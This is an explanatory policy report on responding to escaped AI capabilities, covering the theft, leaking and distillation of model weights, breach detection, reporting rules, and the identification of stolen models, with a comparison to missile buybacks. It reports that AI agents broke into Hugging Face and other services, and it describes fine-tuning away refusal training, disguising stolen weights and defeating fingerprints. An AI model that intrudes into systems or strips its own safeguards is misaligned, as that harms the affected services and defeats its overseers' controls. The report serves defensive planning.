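# What can be done after dangerous AI capabilities escape state or lab control

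## What exactly is loose when an AI capability escapes?

Some abilities of advanced AI models could do great damage if the wrong people had them. The three that matter most are breaking into computer systems, helping people make biological weapons, and carrying out AI research with little human help. While only one company has a model with such an ability, it can decide who uses the model and watch what they do with it. The capability escapes when the company loses this exclusive control. A thief may copy the model, an insider may leak it, the developer may publish it, or somebody else may build its equal. The options left to governments, developers and likely victims depend on who has the capability and in what form, which is usually a file.

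The evidence for the three dangers is uneven. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real cyberattacks, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026 an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, according to the German broadcaster DW. For biological weapons, the evidence comes mostly from tests. In 2025 several companies added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. Automated AI research is dangerous indirectly, since a model that can do a researcher's work can help its holder build a more dangerous successor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, therefore counts such models as catastrophically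 dangerous even if they could not hurt anyone directly. It also counts models that somebody could modify into a catastrophically dangerous one.

### A file of numbers

A finished AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, a cluster of computers runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the output. Whatever the model has learned is in the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input.

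Running a finished model to get an answer is called inference, and it is far cheaper than training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Barnett puts a frontier training run at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, while the resulting model can run on a cluster of only a few. Someone who takes the weights avoids the expense of training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes weights as the end product of the developer's whole investment. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how ready the US government is for AI-related threats, quotes an earlier analysis, according to which a thief could in "some (though not all) cases" use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". The qualification matters because the weights are of little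 use to someone who lacks suitable chips or people who can set the model up.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer. When customers use a closed model, one whose weights stay with the company that made it, their requests go to machines the developer controls, which run the model and send back the answers. The developer can therefore read the traffic, ban an account, repair a flaw for every user at once or switch the whole thing off. Someone with a copy of the weights runs the model on their own machines or rented ones, so the developer can't see the requests or switch the model off. The holder doesn't get later versions or help from the developer's engineers, but the copy keeps working as it did on the day it was made.

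A model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse or block harmful requests, are either left behind when its weights leave the developer's servers or can be removed afterwards. Filters on inputs and outputs, and staff who look for suspicious accounts, stay with the developer. The developer also trains the model to refuse, and that training is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a new and much smaller set of examples. If the examples show the model complying with harmful requests, it refuses less often or stops refusing. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of changing a model's behaviour this way as minimal, and they cite research in which well-meaning users weakened the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for something else.

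A developer can partly address this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and fine-tuning has less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which this worked ten times better against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may remove some of the model's useful abilities. OpenAI used some of these protective techniques in the open-weight models it published in August 2025, whose weights anyone can download. It reported that even versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. That is encouraging for models that a developer prepares for publication, but it helps less with a stolen closed model, whose developer may have kept the dangerous knowledge in because legitimate customers wanted it and the outer safeguards seemed sufficient.

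The file is also small for something so valuable. The weights of the top open-weight models come to about 1 terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a portable drive. Network speeds come in bits and file sizes in bytes, with eight bits to the byte, so sending that much over a 1 gigabit-per-second link, the speed of a good office or home connection, takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

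or 2 hours and 13 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second it takes 13 minutes. A thief who trickled the file out at 1 megabit per second to avoid notice would need about 93 days, and in that time the developer has some chance of catching the transfer. Once it has finished, the receiver can make further copies at the speed of a disk.

Even the developer may not know how many copies exist. Training spreads the weights over many chips, and engineers save intermediate versions. Barnett points out that even a developer that had deleted every copy could hardly prove it to a rival government, and calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

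### How a capability gets out

Theft is the route that gets the most attention. An outsider breaks in, or an employee walks out with a drive, and nothing is visibly missing because the developer still has its own copy. The developer can then go to the police or its government, which may be able to reach the thief, but it has no technical control over the stolen copy. A leak, in which somebody with legitimate access passes the weights on, leaves the developer in the same position. In 2024 RAND, the American research organisation, counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

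Publication is an escape that the developer chooses, and it can happen in stages. A developer can open a model to users through an app, then to programmers through an interface to its servers (an API), and then let customers fine-tune it on those servers. It can still withdraw any of these kinds of access, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. A licence may forbid particular uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms bind anyone determined to ignore them. They cite Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

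Distillation can copy some of a model's capabilities without taking its weights. Somebody sends the model a very large number of requests, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Developers normally use the technique on their own models, but using it on a competitor's model without permission is disputed, and in 2026 the dispute became a matter between governments. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. The presidential adviser Michael Kratsios said that they let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"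 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The most detailed accusation came in September, in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation from three US security and law-enforcement agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). They also allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Some of the detail is doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was on sale before August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints months earlier, so the general accusation does not depend on that list. The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and not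 a supplement to it, is harder to check from outside.

The original developer can disrupt distillation while it is happening, because the copying takes a long time and runs through the developer's own servers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three measures. Developers should look for unusual patterns, such as a new account that immediately runs at maximum usage. They should subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the collected data less useful. They should also share information with cloud providers and rival developers, since distillers spread their requests over many services and switch automatically when one blocks them. These measures work only while the requests continue. Once someone has trained a model on the answers, the original developer has no more control over it than over a stolen model.

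If another company develops the same capability independently, the first developer has no means of stopping it, because nothing was taken from the first developer. The later company is also likely to need less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is very wide, but even the low estimate is a problem for anyone relying on exclusivity. If a training run takes 100,000 GPUs today, a run of the same length and result would take about 33,000 a year later on the low estimate and fewer than 1,700 on the high one. A government may still have some influence over the later company through things that everyone building AI needs, especially chips.

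### One holder, a few, or everyone

Once a capability has escaped, the route it took matters less than the number of holders, meaning people, companies or states with a copy. Suppose first that there is one known holder. *AI Emergency Preparedness* works through such a case, in which a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model from an American developer. The thief probably wants to keep the model to itself, since its advantage shrinks with every other party that gets a copy. Because the holder is known, there is also somebody to talk to, threaten, punish or sabotage.

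A small closed group, such as a criminal gang and its customers or a circle of outside researchers who received the weights on trust, is harder to contain. Barnett thinks that authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading beyond such a group, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Acting quickly and knowing who the members are both matter a great deal.

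Once anyone can download the model, there is nobody to bargain with. If it is small enough to run on hardware that no government monitors, which Barnett considers very likely for frontier models, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible. The remaining options are to make the hardware harder to get, protect the targets, or wait until the model no longer offers an advantage.

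Capabilities move between these situations in only one direction, from fewer holders to more. A single holder can make a model public with one upload, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. Pressuring a lone holder is therefore risky if the holder can respond by publishing. Capabilities can also escape through a combination of routes. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation, publish the weights of leading models. If the accusation is right, capabilities from closed American models have reached the public through distillation and then publication, without anyone stealing a file.

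A victim that discovers its weights have been copied may not know whether the thief has passed them on, so it may have to base the first days of its response on guesses.

### How much has actually been stolen?

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. The absence of a confirmed theft is consistent with RAND's count of leaks, because a leak can happen without a break-in.

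The closest thing to a documented theft since then happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders first used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts, a breach the company discovered on 6 October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. ("Secrets" here are the digital keys that let people and programs into an account.) In the second breach, on 23 October, attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and a day later they used it to reach those machines and run their own workload (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

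The "incomplete models" included unfinished weights belonging to a few of the hosting company's customers, according to Yang Liang's article on the company's notice for the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026). Yang also says the attackers were after access keys to AI services, which criminals resell so that buyers can run models at the victim's expense. If so, the weights were not their main target. The criminals did get access to weights without permission, but the accounts do not establish that anyone came away with a working copy. No confirmed theft of a leading developer's finished weights appears to have become public by early December 2026.

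The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no thief has put a frontier model on the internet, because people would notice within hours. It is much weaker evidence that no intelligence service has stolen one, since a service would have every reason to keep quiet about a theft the owner cannot see. Security in the industry is not strong enough to rule out such a theft either. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders while others have made no public commitment, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. They expect some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years.

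### Four questions for the historical comparisons

There are so few cases of stolen weights that most of the evidence on what works after an escape has to come from other things that escaped control: shoulder-fired missiles, guns, nuclear material, and intelligence agencies' hacking tools. Each resembles a model file only in some respects, and the answers to four questions determine which lessons apply to AI.

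Copies of escaped model weights cannot be tallied the way missing missiles can. If an arsenal held 500 missiles and 400 have been found, searchers know that 100 are still missing. With weights, there is no starting number, and the number of copies can change overnight.

A holder who sells the authorities a drive of model weights may still have an identical drive at home, and the authorities have no reliable way to find out. A rifle buyback doesn't have this problem, because the seller no longer has that rifle.

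An escaped model does not wear out, because its file can be copied to new disks indefinitely. A stolen weapon may become useless even if nobody recovers it, since batteries die and explosives degrade. The model might still become less useful if defenders repair the flaws it is good at exploiting or if newer models far outperform it, but that depends on what other people do and how quickly.

Using escaped model weights requires computing hardware, and how scarce that hardware is depends on the use. Running one copy of a terabyte-sized model takes a handful of high-end chips, which a holder can buy or rent. Running thousands of copies at once, for a hacking campaign or AI research, requires a data centre.

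## What has to happen in the first days?

When a developer discovers that its model weights have been stolen, probably only the thief has a copy, though that may soon change. To stop the file from spreading at this stage, someone has to reach one person or organisation, or perhaps just the rented server where the thief has stored it. Barnett's cautious view that authorities might contain a model within a small group applies only to this period.

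The chance of containing the file falls quickly as the number of holders grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance of passing the file on, or losing it to another thief, within a month. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of n holders does so is 0.95ⁿ, which is 95% for one holder, 60% for ten and 0.6% for a hundred. Real holders aren't independent, and an intelligence service keeps secrets better than a criminal gang's customers do. But containment fails as soon as one holder uploads the file, however careful the rest are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) identifies no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing their copies of weights that are already public, and takedown requests reach only some of the places where copies are stored.

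### Noticing the theft

Stealing a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has to notice the copying itself. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to keeping a registry of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model, and to setting up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Investigators can also use the registry after a theft to identify which machines to examine.

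A thief copying a terabyte of weights at 10 megabits per second would have about a fifth of the file after two days. If staff cut the connection then, the partial file would be close to useless for running the model. At 100 megabits per second, the thief would have the whole file in 22 hours.

The best recent evidence on response times comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although nobody stole any weights. The intruders were OpenAI models that the company had been testing without their usual safeguards. According to Hugging Face's analysis, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, the hacking ran from 9 to 13 July, and one of the two agents was inside for about two and a half days before the main attack. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI confirmed its models' role only about ten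 days after the intrusion, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

A connection of about 46 megabits per second can send a terabyte in two days, and many home connections are faster. A developer that took two days to react to a theft of weights would usually be too late to interrupt it. AI companies hopefully watch their weights more closely than Hugging Face watched the internal datasets that the agents reached. Still, Hugging Face is a technically skilled company, and the main attack happened on a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

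The investigators also lost time because leading commercial models refused to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events, since the logs contained real attack commands. The team turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users access without the restrictive filters. Arranging such access for likely responders before an incident would require little of developers.

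### What did the thief take?

The danger depends on which file of model weights got out. The finished model is the worst loss in most respects because it can be used immediately. A checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, may be less capable, but it may also lack the training that makes the finished model refuse harmful requests, so a thief wouldn't have to remove it. Some developers keep a version with few or no safeguards for testing, which would leave a thief little or nothing to remove. The EU Code expects them to give outside evaluators access to such a version where appropriate.

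Investigators need to find out early whether the stolen weights were encrypted and, if so, whether the thief also took the key, because an encrypted file is unusable without it. Signatories of the EU Code commit to encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit as appropriate, and to decrypting them only in temporary memory for legitimate use. But an intruder who gets into a machine while the model is running may be able to read the decrypted weights.

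Other files matter as well. The training code helps a competent group build the next model even if the stolen one is mediocre. A thief who has copied the filters that screen requests and answers can practise getting past them in private and then attack the developer's hosted service. Stolen passwords and access keys let the thief get back into the developer's systems.

Who can act against a stolen copy depends on who stole it. Local police may be able to reach an employee with a drive at home that evening, but not a foreign intelligence service. Identifying the thief tends to take time, however. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it published its disclosure on 16 July, and found out only because OpenAI came forward, which a thief has no reason to do. Most of the work doesn't depend on knowing who the thief is, so a developer should start on it before the thief is identified.

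### Closing the route and halting the hosted model

A security team that finds an intruder copying model weights should cut the connection. Teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn how far the intrusion reaches, but in this case every hour of waiting lets the intruder copy more of the file. The team should also save the logs and the contents of the affected machines' memory, since a restart may erase both.

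Hugging Face's later steps are a reasonable template. It revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what may run on its computing clusters, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to the police. Replacing credentials as a precaution is easy to skip, but probably shouldn't be skipped. Fireworks AI was breached a second time less than three weeks after discovering the first breach.

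The developer can also switch off its own hosted version of the model. Past cases show this is feasible. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, according to Casper and colleagues. In June 2026, US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days, until the company restored it with a filter against one technique for finding software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware. After the July incident, OpenAI shut down its model-testing systems to assess the damage.

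Suspending the developer's own service does not disable a stolen copy of the model. A halt makes sense if the thief got in through the machines that serve customers, if someone is still extracting data through the service, or if the thief now knows how to defeat its filters. Otherwise it may do harm, because defenders lose access to the model while the thief still has a working copy. If the model is good at finding software flaws, its owners' best use of the first week may be to run it on widely used software and report the flaws to the companies that can fix them. This is a reason to suspend access selectively and keep vetted defenders connected.

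### Whom to warn, and what to publish

The developer should tell the government before anyone else, without waiting for a complete account of what happened. Intelligence agencies may recognise the intruder from other cases, and the police can ask a cloud provider to preserve or seize a server that the developer has no control over. That request is useful only if the developer reports the incident while the file may still be on the server.

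Likely targets need more detail than the news that a model was stolen. A software company can act on a list of the flaws the model found during the developer's tests, because the thief can probably use the model to find them again. The NSA gave Microsoft a similar warning about one of the NSA's own exploits. If the model could help with biological weapons, public-health agencies and companies that make DNA to order would need to know what kind of help it gives.

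Notification after the July incident came in stages. OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, and by 29 July it had confirmed that they had also got into four accounts on four other publicly available services (Fortune, 2026). It did not name the services and said it would notify their owners directly, though one of them, Modal Labs, became known through the press. Telling the victims privately and giving the public a number is sensible. But by then more than two weeks had passed since the attack ended, and an owner who has heard nothing in that time has no particular reason to check the logs.

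Deciding what to tell the public about stolen weights is harder. An announcement lets people who aren't obvious targets take precautions, and it may bring in tips. But potential buyers also learn that there is something to buy, and a thief who had planned to exploit the model quietly has one less reason to keep it secret. The developer can reasonably give the most likely targets a short head start, then announce the theft and describe the danger in general terms. It can withhold how the thief got in until others have fixed the same vulnerability, along with anything that would show the thief how much investigators know. Waiting much longer to announce the theft is hard to defend, because targets nobody thought of would have no warning in the meantime.

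### Must a developer report stolen weights?

The EU Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with this directly. The table follows the text of each, using AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for SB 53 and the final wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) for the RAISE Act.

| Rules | Does theft alone trigger a report? | Recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
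|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days after becoming aware | Voluntary; applies to signatories |
| California SB 53 | No, only if it results in death or bodily injury | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No, only if it results in death or bodily injury | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after establishing the incident or having good reason to believe in it | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

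The EU Code has by far the widest reporting trigger. It defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself, so an incident can qualify without proof that a full copy left. Suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. The first report must cover, as far as the developer knows, what happened, which model was involved, how the developer is responding and what it recommends the authorities do. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to reduce the related risks, so a developer could close the case while a thief still has the weights.

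The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents partly open, and companies that have not signed it are not bound by the five-day limit. According to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for those already on the market.

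California lawmakers narrowed their bill before passing it, so that certain kinds of incident would count only if they "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the state Legislature. New York then adopted the same condition for stolen weights. Both states have a faster rule for emergencies, which requires a developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the rule covers only a "critical safety incident", and a theft is not one until somebody has been hurt. On a literal reading, a developer could discover that a terrorist group has its weights and owe neither state a report. An incident does count without any injury if the model itself deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

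Requiring an injury before an incident counts spares officials a stream of false alarms, but it is too slow for stolen weights, which by then have probably spread beyond a few holders. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a definition without this condition, under which any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights is a critical safety incident.

New York's deadline is at least short, and missing it can bring civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Even so, none of these deadlines suits containment. In five days, a thief with a 1 gigabit-per-second connection can send out 54 copies of a terabyte-sized model one after another. The deadlines also run only from when the developer discovers the theft, which could be a month after it happened. They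 help ensure that a government eventually hears about the theft, but a developer would have to report it before the deadline for the report to have a chance of helping to catch the file.

### What developers have promised

Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks mostly address stolen weights by trying to prevent the theft. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that each included a commitment to secure the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves.

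OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on incident response. The company keeps one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity. Staff assess an incident's severity and notify the relevant teams, then investigators determine its cause, scope and impact. The company also checks whether the law requires it to report the incident and whether it should contact anyone outside for other reasons. All of this would apply to the theft of a model, but the chapter has no steps specific to theft. It has no deadline for warning software companies, no conditions for halting the hosted version and no plan for finding the stolen copy. Anthropic says its own compliance framework covers both the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents.

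The law gives companies little reason to publish more. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, but a theft without injuries is not one. Developers can also reasonably object that a detailed public plan could help a thief. They could instead share the plan with a government in confidence and rehearse it together. Most importantly, developers can decide in advance, without publishing anything, who has the authority to cut a connection or call an agency at any hour.

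### Recognising the model when it reappears

If the first days go badly, an unfamiliar company might start selling access to a suspiciously good model some months later. How the original developer can check whether that model is the stolen one depends on whether the developer can obtain the model file or only its answers.

An exact copy of a file is easy to recognise. The developer computes a hash, a short string derived from the whole file, and gives it to hosting sites and cloud providers, which can compare it with the hashes of files their customers store. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this catches only holders careless enough to leave the file unaltered.

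Copying is much harder to hide when examiners compare the weights themselves. Two models trained separately from different random starting points end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. If the weights were independent random numbers, the correlation between two unrelated models with n weights each would typically differ from zero by about 1/√n, or roughly 0.00003 for a billion weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a stolen and lightly retrained copy should still correlate strongly with the original. Even a correlation of 0.01 would be more than 300 standard deviations from chance. Real weights are not independent random numbers, so the true margin is smaller, but it is still large. A thief can disguise the copy by shuffling the model's internal units and rewiring their connections to match, which leaves its answers unchanged.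 Examiners then have to undo the shuffling or compare quantities that it does not affect.

This works for a seized drive or a public upload. A company that sells access to a model does not hand over its weights, so the developer has to work from the model's answers.

A developer can make stolen copies of a model easier to identify by planting a fingerprint, but only before the theft. During training, the developer teaches the model to give a particular odd reply to each of several secret prompts. If an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the expected reply to each prompt, and the prompts are independent, its chance of matching three is one in a billion. False accusations are therefore unlikely, but missed thefts are a problem. Further training can remove the replies, a filter can block strange prompts before they reach the model, and a thief who also took the training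 data may find the secret prompts in it.

The other way needs no preparation. The developer sends the same large set of prompts to the suspect service and to its own model, and compares how often each gives particular answers. This test can miss a stolen model if the seller hides the resemblance by adding its own instructions, compressing the model or changing how randomly it picks words. It can also wrongly flag a model built without stolen weights, if its makers distilled it from the original. Given how much distillation American agencies allege, a Chinese model's resemblance to Claude is weak evidence that anyone stole Claude's weights.

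Screening many services produces more false alarms. Suppose a test catches 90% of stolen models and wrongly flags 1% of others. If one service in a thousand runs the stolen model, the test will wrongly flag about ten services, and any given flagged service will have only about an 8% chance of running the stolen model. Repeating the test with new prompts removes errors due to chance, but not false matches with models that resemble the stolen one because of distillation. A match therefore justifies a closer look or a request for a court order to inspect the weights, but is too weak to justify sanctions on its own.

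It is uncertain how well any of these methods would work against a thief trying to hide a frontier model. Error rates measured on public models may not apply, because the owners of those models have no reason to disguise them. Casper and colleagues list provenance and forensics among the open technical problems for open-weight models, which are often modified and redistributed several times in different countries. The same would presumably happen to a stolen model that became public. If a foreign intelligence service keeps the model for its own use, investigators may have no file to examine and no way to query the model, and the original developer may never learn where its weights went.

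## How completely have loose missiles been recovered?

Governments have spent more than thirty years trying to recover shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, known as man-portable air-defence systems or MANPADS, from the wrong people. They are about five feet long, weigh 30 to 40 pounds and fit in the back of a truck, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Proliferation*. Like stolen model weights, they are easy to hide and work without the original owner's help. Two big searches, in Afghanistan and Libya, left most of the missiles unaccounted for, while a much smaller operation in Somalia recovered nearly all of them.

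### The CIA tries to buy back its Stingers

In 1986 the United States began giving Stinger missiles to the mujahideen, the Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army. The CIA shipped the missiles to the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service, which decided who got them. The Americans had agreed to supply 1,000 to 1,200 missiles a year and 250 gripstocks, the reusable handles that fire them, according to *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (Kunkle, 2023).

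Many commanders saved their missiles for the fight they expected against the Afghan government after the Soviets left. The ISI counted only 187 firings by August 1987, about a year after the first deliveries. The CIA nevertheless loosened the rules on handing out Stingers that year, and Kunkle quotes an American intelligence source as saying, "We were handing them out like lollipops."

Soviet special forces had already captured four missiles in an ambush early in 1987, and another 16 had ended up in Iran. Kunkle writes that Iranian border guards seized the 16 from a group that had strayed into Iran, while the Congressional Research Service (2004) says Iran bought them.

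The CIA's buyback, Operation MIAS (for "Missing in Action Stingers"), began in 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Schmetzer (1992), in *CIA Buying Back Missiles It Once Gave Away*, reported that by late 1992 Western intelligence sources in Peshawar, the Pakistani city where much of the trade took place, described the agency's success rate as "not good". The agency was then willing to pay up to about $70,000 for a Stinger that had originally cost $20,000. Arms dealers in a nearby border town put the going rate at about $80,000, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*. The American offer later rose to as much as $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' 2001 article *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*.

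The CIA was bidding against Iran and North Korea, among others. Even the Afghan government had bought Stingers from its enemies, for $10,000 each, a former Kabul police officer told Schmetzer. The market was also chaotic. One guerrilla turned up at a Western diplomat's house in Peshawar offering two Stingers for $40,000 each, and said he had brought them over the border by camel. The diplomat passed him on to the Americans and never heard whether they bought the missiles.

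*Blunders Alleged in Plan to Recover U.S. Stingers* (1994), a Washington Post story carried in the Roanoke Times, reports that Congress authorised more than $65 million for the programme over three years, about twice what the United States originally paid for the missiles. The Congressional Research Service traces about $10 million of this to 1992 and $55 million to a renewed effort in the 1994 budget year. It says many observers think the programme recovered perhaps 50 or 100 missiles.

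At $100,000 apiece, the $65 million budget would have bought 650 Stingers, roughly the number still missing. The budget also had to cover agents and middlemen, and rivals could have raised their bids, but a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the result. Schroeder gives other reasons in *Global efforts to control MANPADS*. The missiles were scattered among many independent groups. The CIA had kept away from the front so it could deny its role, and it had little idea where the missiles were. Commanders it did find often refused to sell, because a Stinger was a status symbol and the Afghan Air Force was still attacking them.

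### How many Stingers never came back?

The CIA's accounts of the programme were still classified when Schroeder wrote, nearly two decades after it began, so outsiders had to rely on estimates of how many missiles were supplied. Most estimates are about 1,000. RFE/RL (2005), the American-funded broadcaster, gives 2,000, but a correspondent for Jane's Defence Weekly told it that some of those may never have left Pakistan.

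The number fired is just as uncertain. By the time Soviet forces left in 1989, people credited the Stinger with downing nearly 270 aircraft. The ISI claimed that 75% of the missiles fired up to August 1987 had hit something. If each hit brought down an aircraft and the rate held for the whole war, the mujahideen fired about 270 ÷ 0.75 = 360 missiles. Subtracting these, and the 50 to 100 the CIA recovered, from a supply of 1,000 leaves 540 to 590. That is close to Schroeder's figure of up to 600 unrecovered in 1996, but the agreement may be luck. Kunkle also reports that a Stinger had roughly a 20% chance of downing an aircraft. At that rate the mujahideen would have needed to fire 1,350, more than most people think they received.

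Later estimates are lower but no more consistent. The Congressional Research Service reports that experts commonly thought 200 to 300 Stingers were missing before the American invasion of 2001, and that press estimates had fallen to 50 to 70 by 2004. But in October 2002 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing*, described deals in Kandahar at $120,000 per missile and reported more than 200 missing.

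The known recoveries in those years are far too small to explain a fall from 600 to 70. The Afghan government handed over "dozens" in February 2002, and RFE/RL mentions four more from a UN disarmament programme. Owners had presumably fired or sold some of the missing missiles, and others had probably broken or stopped working with age. Part of the apparent fall may also come from analysts using different starting totals.

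The Congressional Research Service's account does not include the attack the CIA feared, in which terrorists would fire a Stinger at an airliner. Iran fired a Stinger at American helicopters, India blamed one for the loss of a military helicopter over Kashmir in 1999, and the Taliban fired some at American aircraft in 2001 but hit none. The men who shot at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, in November 2002 used Soviet-designed SA-7s, an older and more common type, and missed.

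### The search in Libya

The Americans moved much faster in Libya. Months of fighting and NATO bombing in 2011 left many of Muammar Qaddafi's weapons depots open to looters. In September, while Qaddafi was still alive, the State Department was planning to spend an additional $10 million on destroying missiles and securing depots, according to CNAS (2011), a Washington think tank. The United States eventually pledged $40 million, and its weapons experts worked inside Libyan teams, according to Government Executive's *Long haul for U.S. to secure weapons stockpiles in Libya* (2012). Britain also helped. Andrew Shapiro, the State Department official in charge, called the work the most extensive American effort of its kind, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Hunt for MANPADS in Libya*.

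In December 2011 Shapiro announced that the teams had secured more than 5,000 MANPADS and that NATO bombs had destroyed "thousands more", according to AFP's *5,000 surface-to-air missiles secured in Libya* (2011). Officials believed that Qaddafi had collected about 20,000 over four decades, so the teams had apparently secured about a quarter. The figure was still about 5,000 in Shapiro's February 2012 update and in a headline that April. In the February speech, he said of the number still missing, "We don't know, and probably never will." Officials may simply have been repeating a round number, but the teams seem to have quickly collected what was still in the depots and then found little of what had left them.

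The 25% recovery rate is doubtful. An analyst at the Cato Institute complained that no American official had explained where the figure of 20,000 missiles came from, and that it was far above earlier published estimates. A complete weapon also needs a gripstock, and Libya probably had far fewer gripstocks than missiles. Under the Stinger agreement there were four or five missiles for each gripstock. If Libya's ratio was similar, 20,000 missiles would have made only 4,000 to 5,000 complete weapons at any one time. The figure of 5,000 recovered includes components, so it may overstate how many missiles were recovered. No one could count the missiles inside a bombed bunker.

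Some of the missing missiles turned up. In February 2012 Algerian security forces found a cache smuggled from Libya, which the Associated Press put at 43 missiles, according to press reports listed by the Federation of American Scientists. In March an American official said missiles were giving Libyan militias "leverage", which suggests many had stayed in the country. A year later a weapons blog identified early SA-7s with Islamist fighters in Mali, and a newspaper reported anti-aircraft missiles among militias in Egypt's Sinai. Libya is a plausible source for both, though other countries in the region also had SA-7s.

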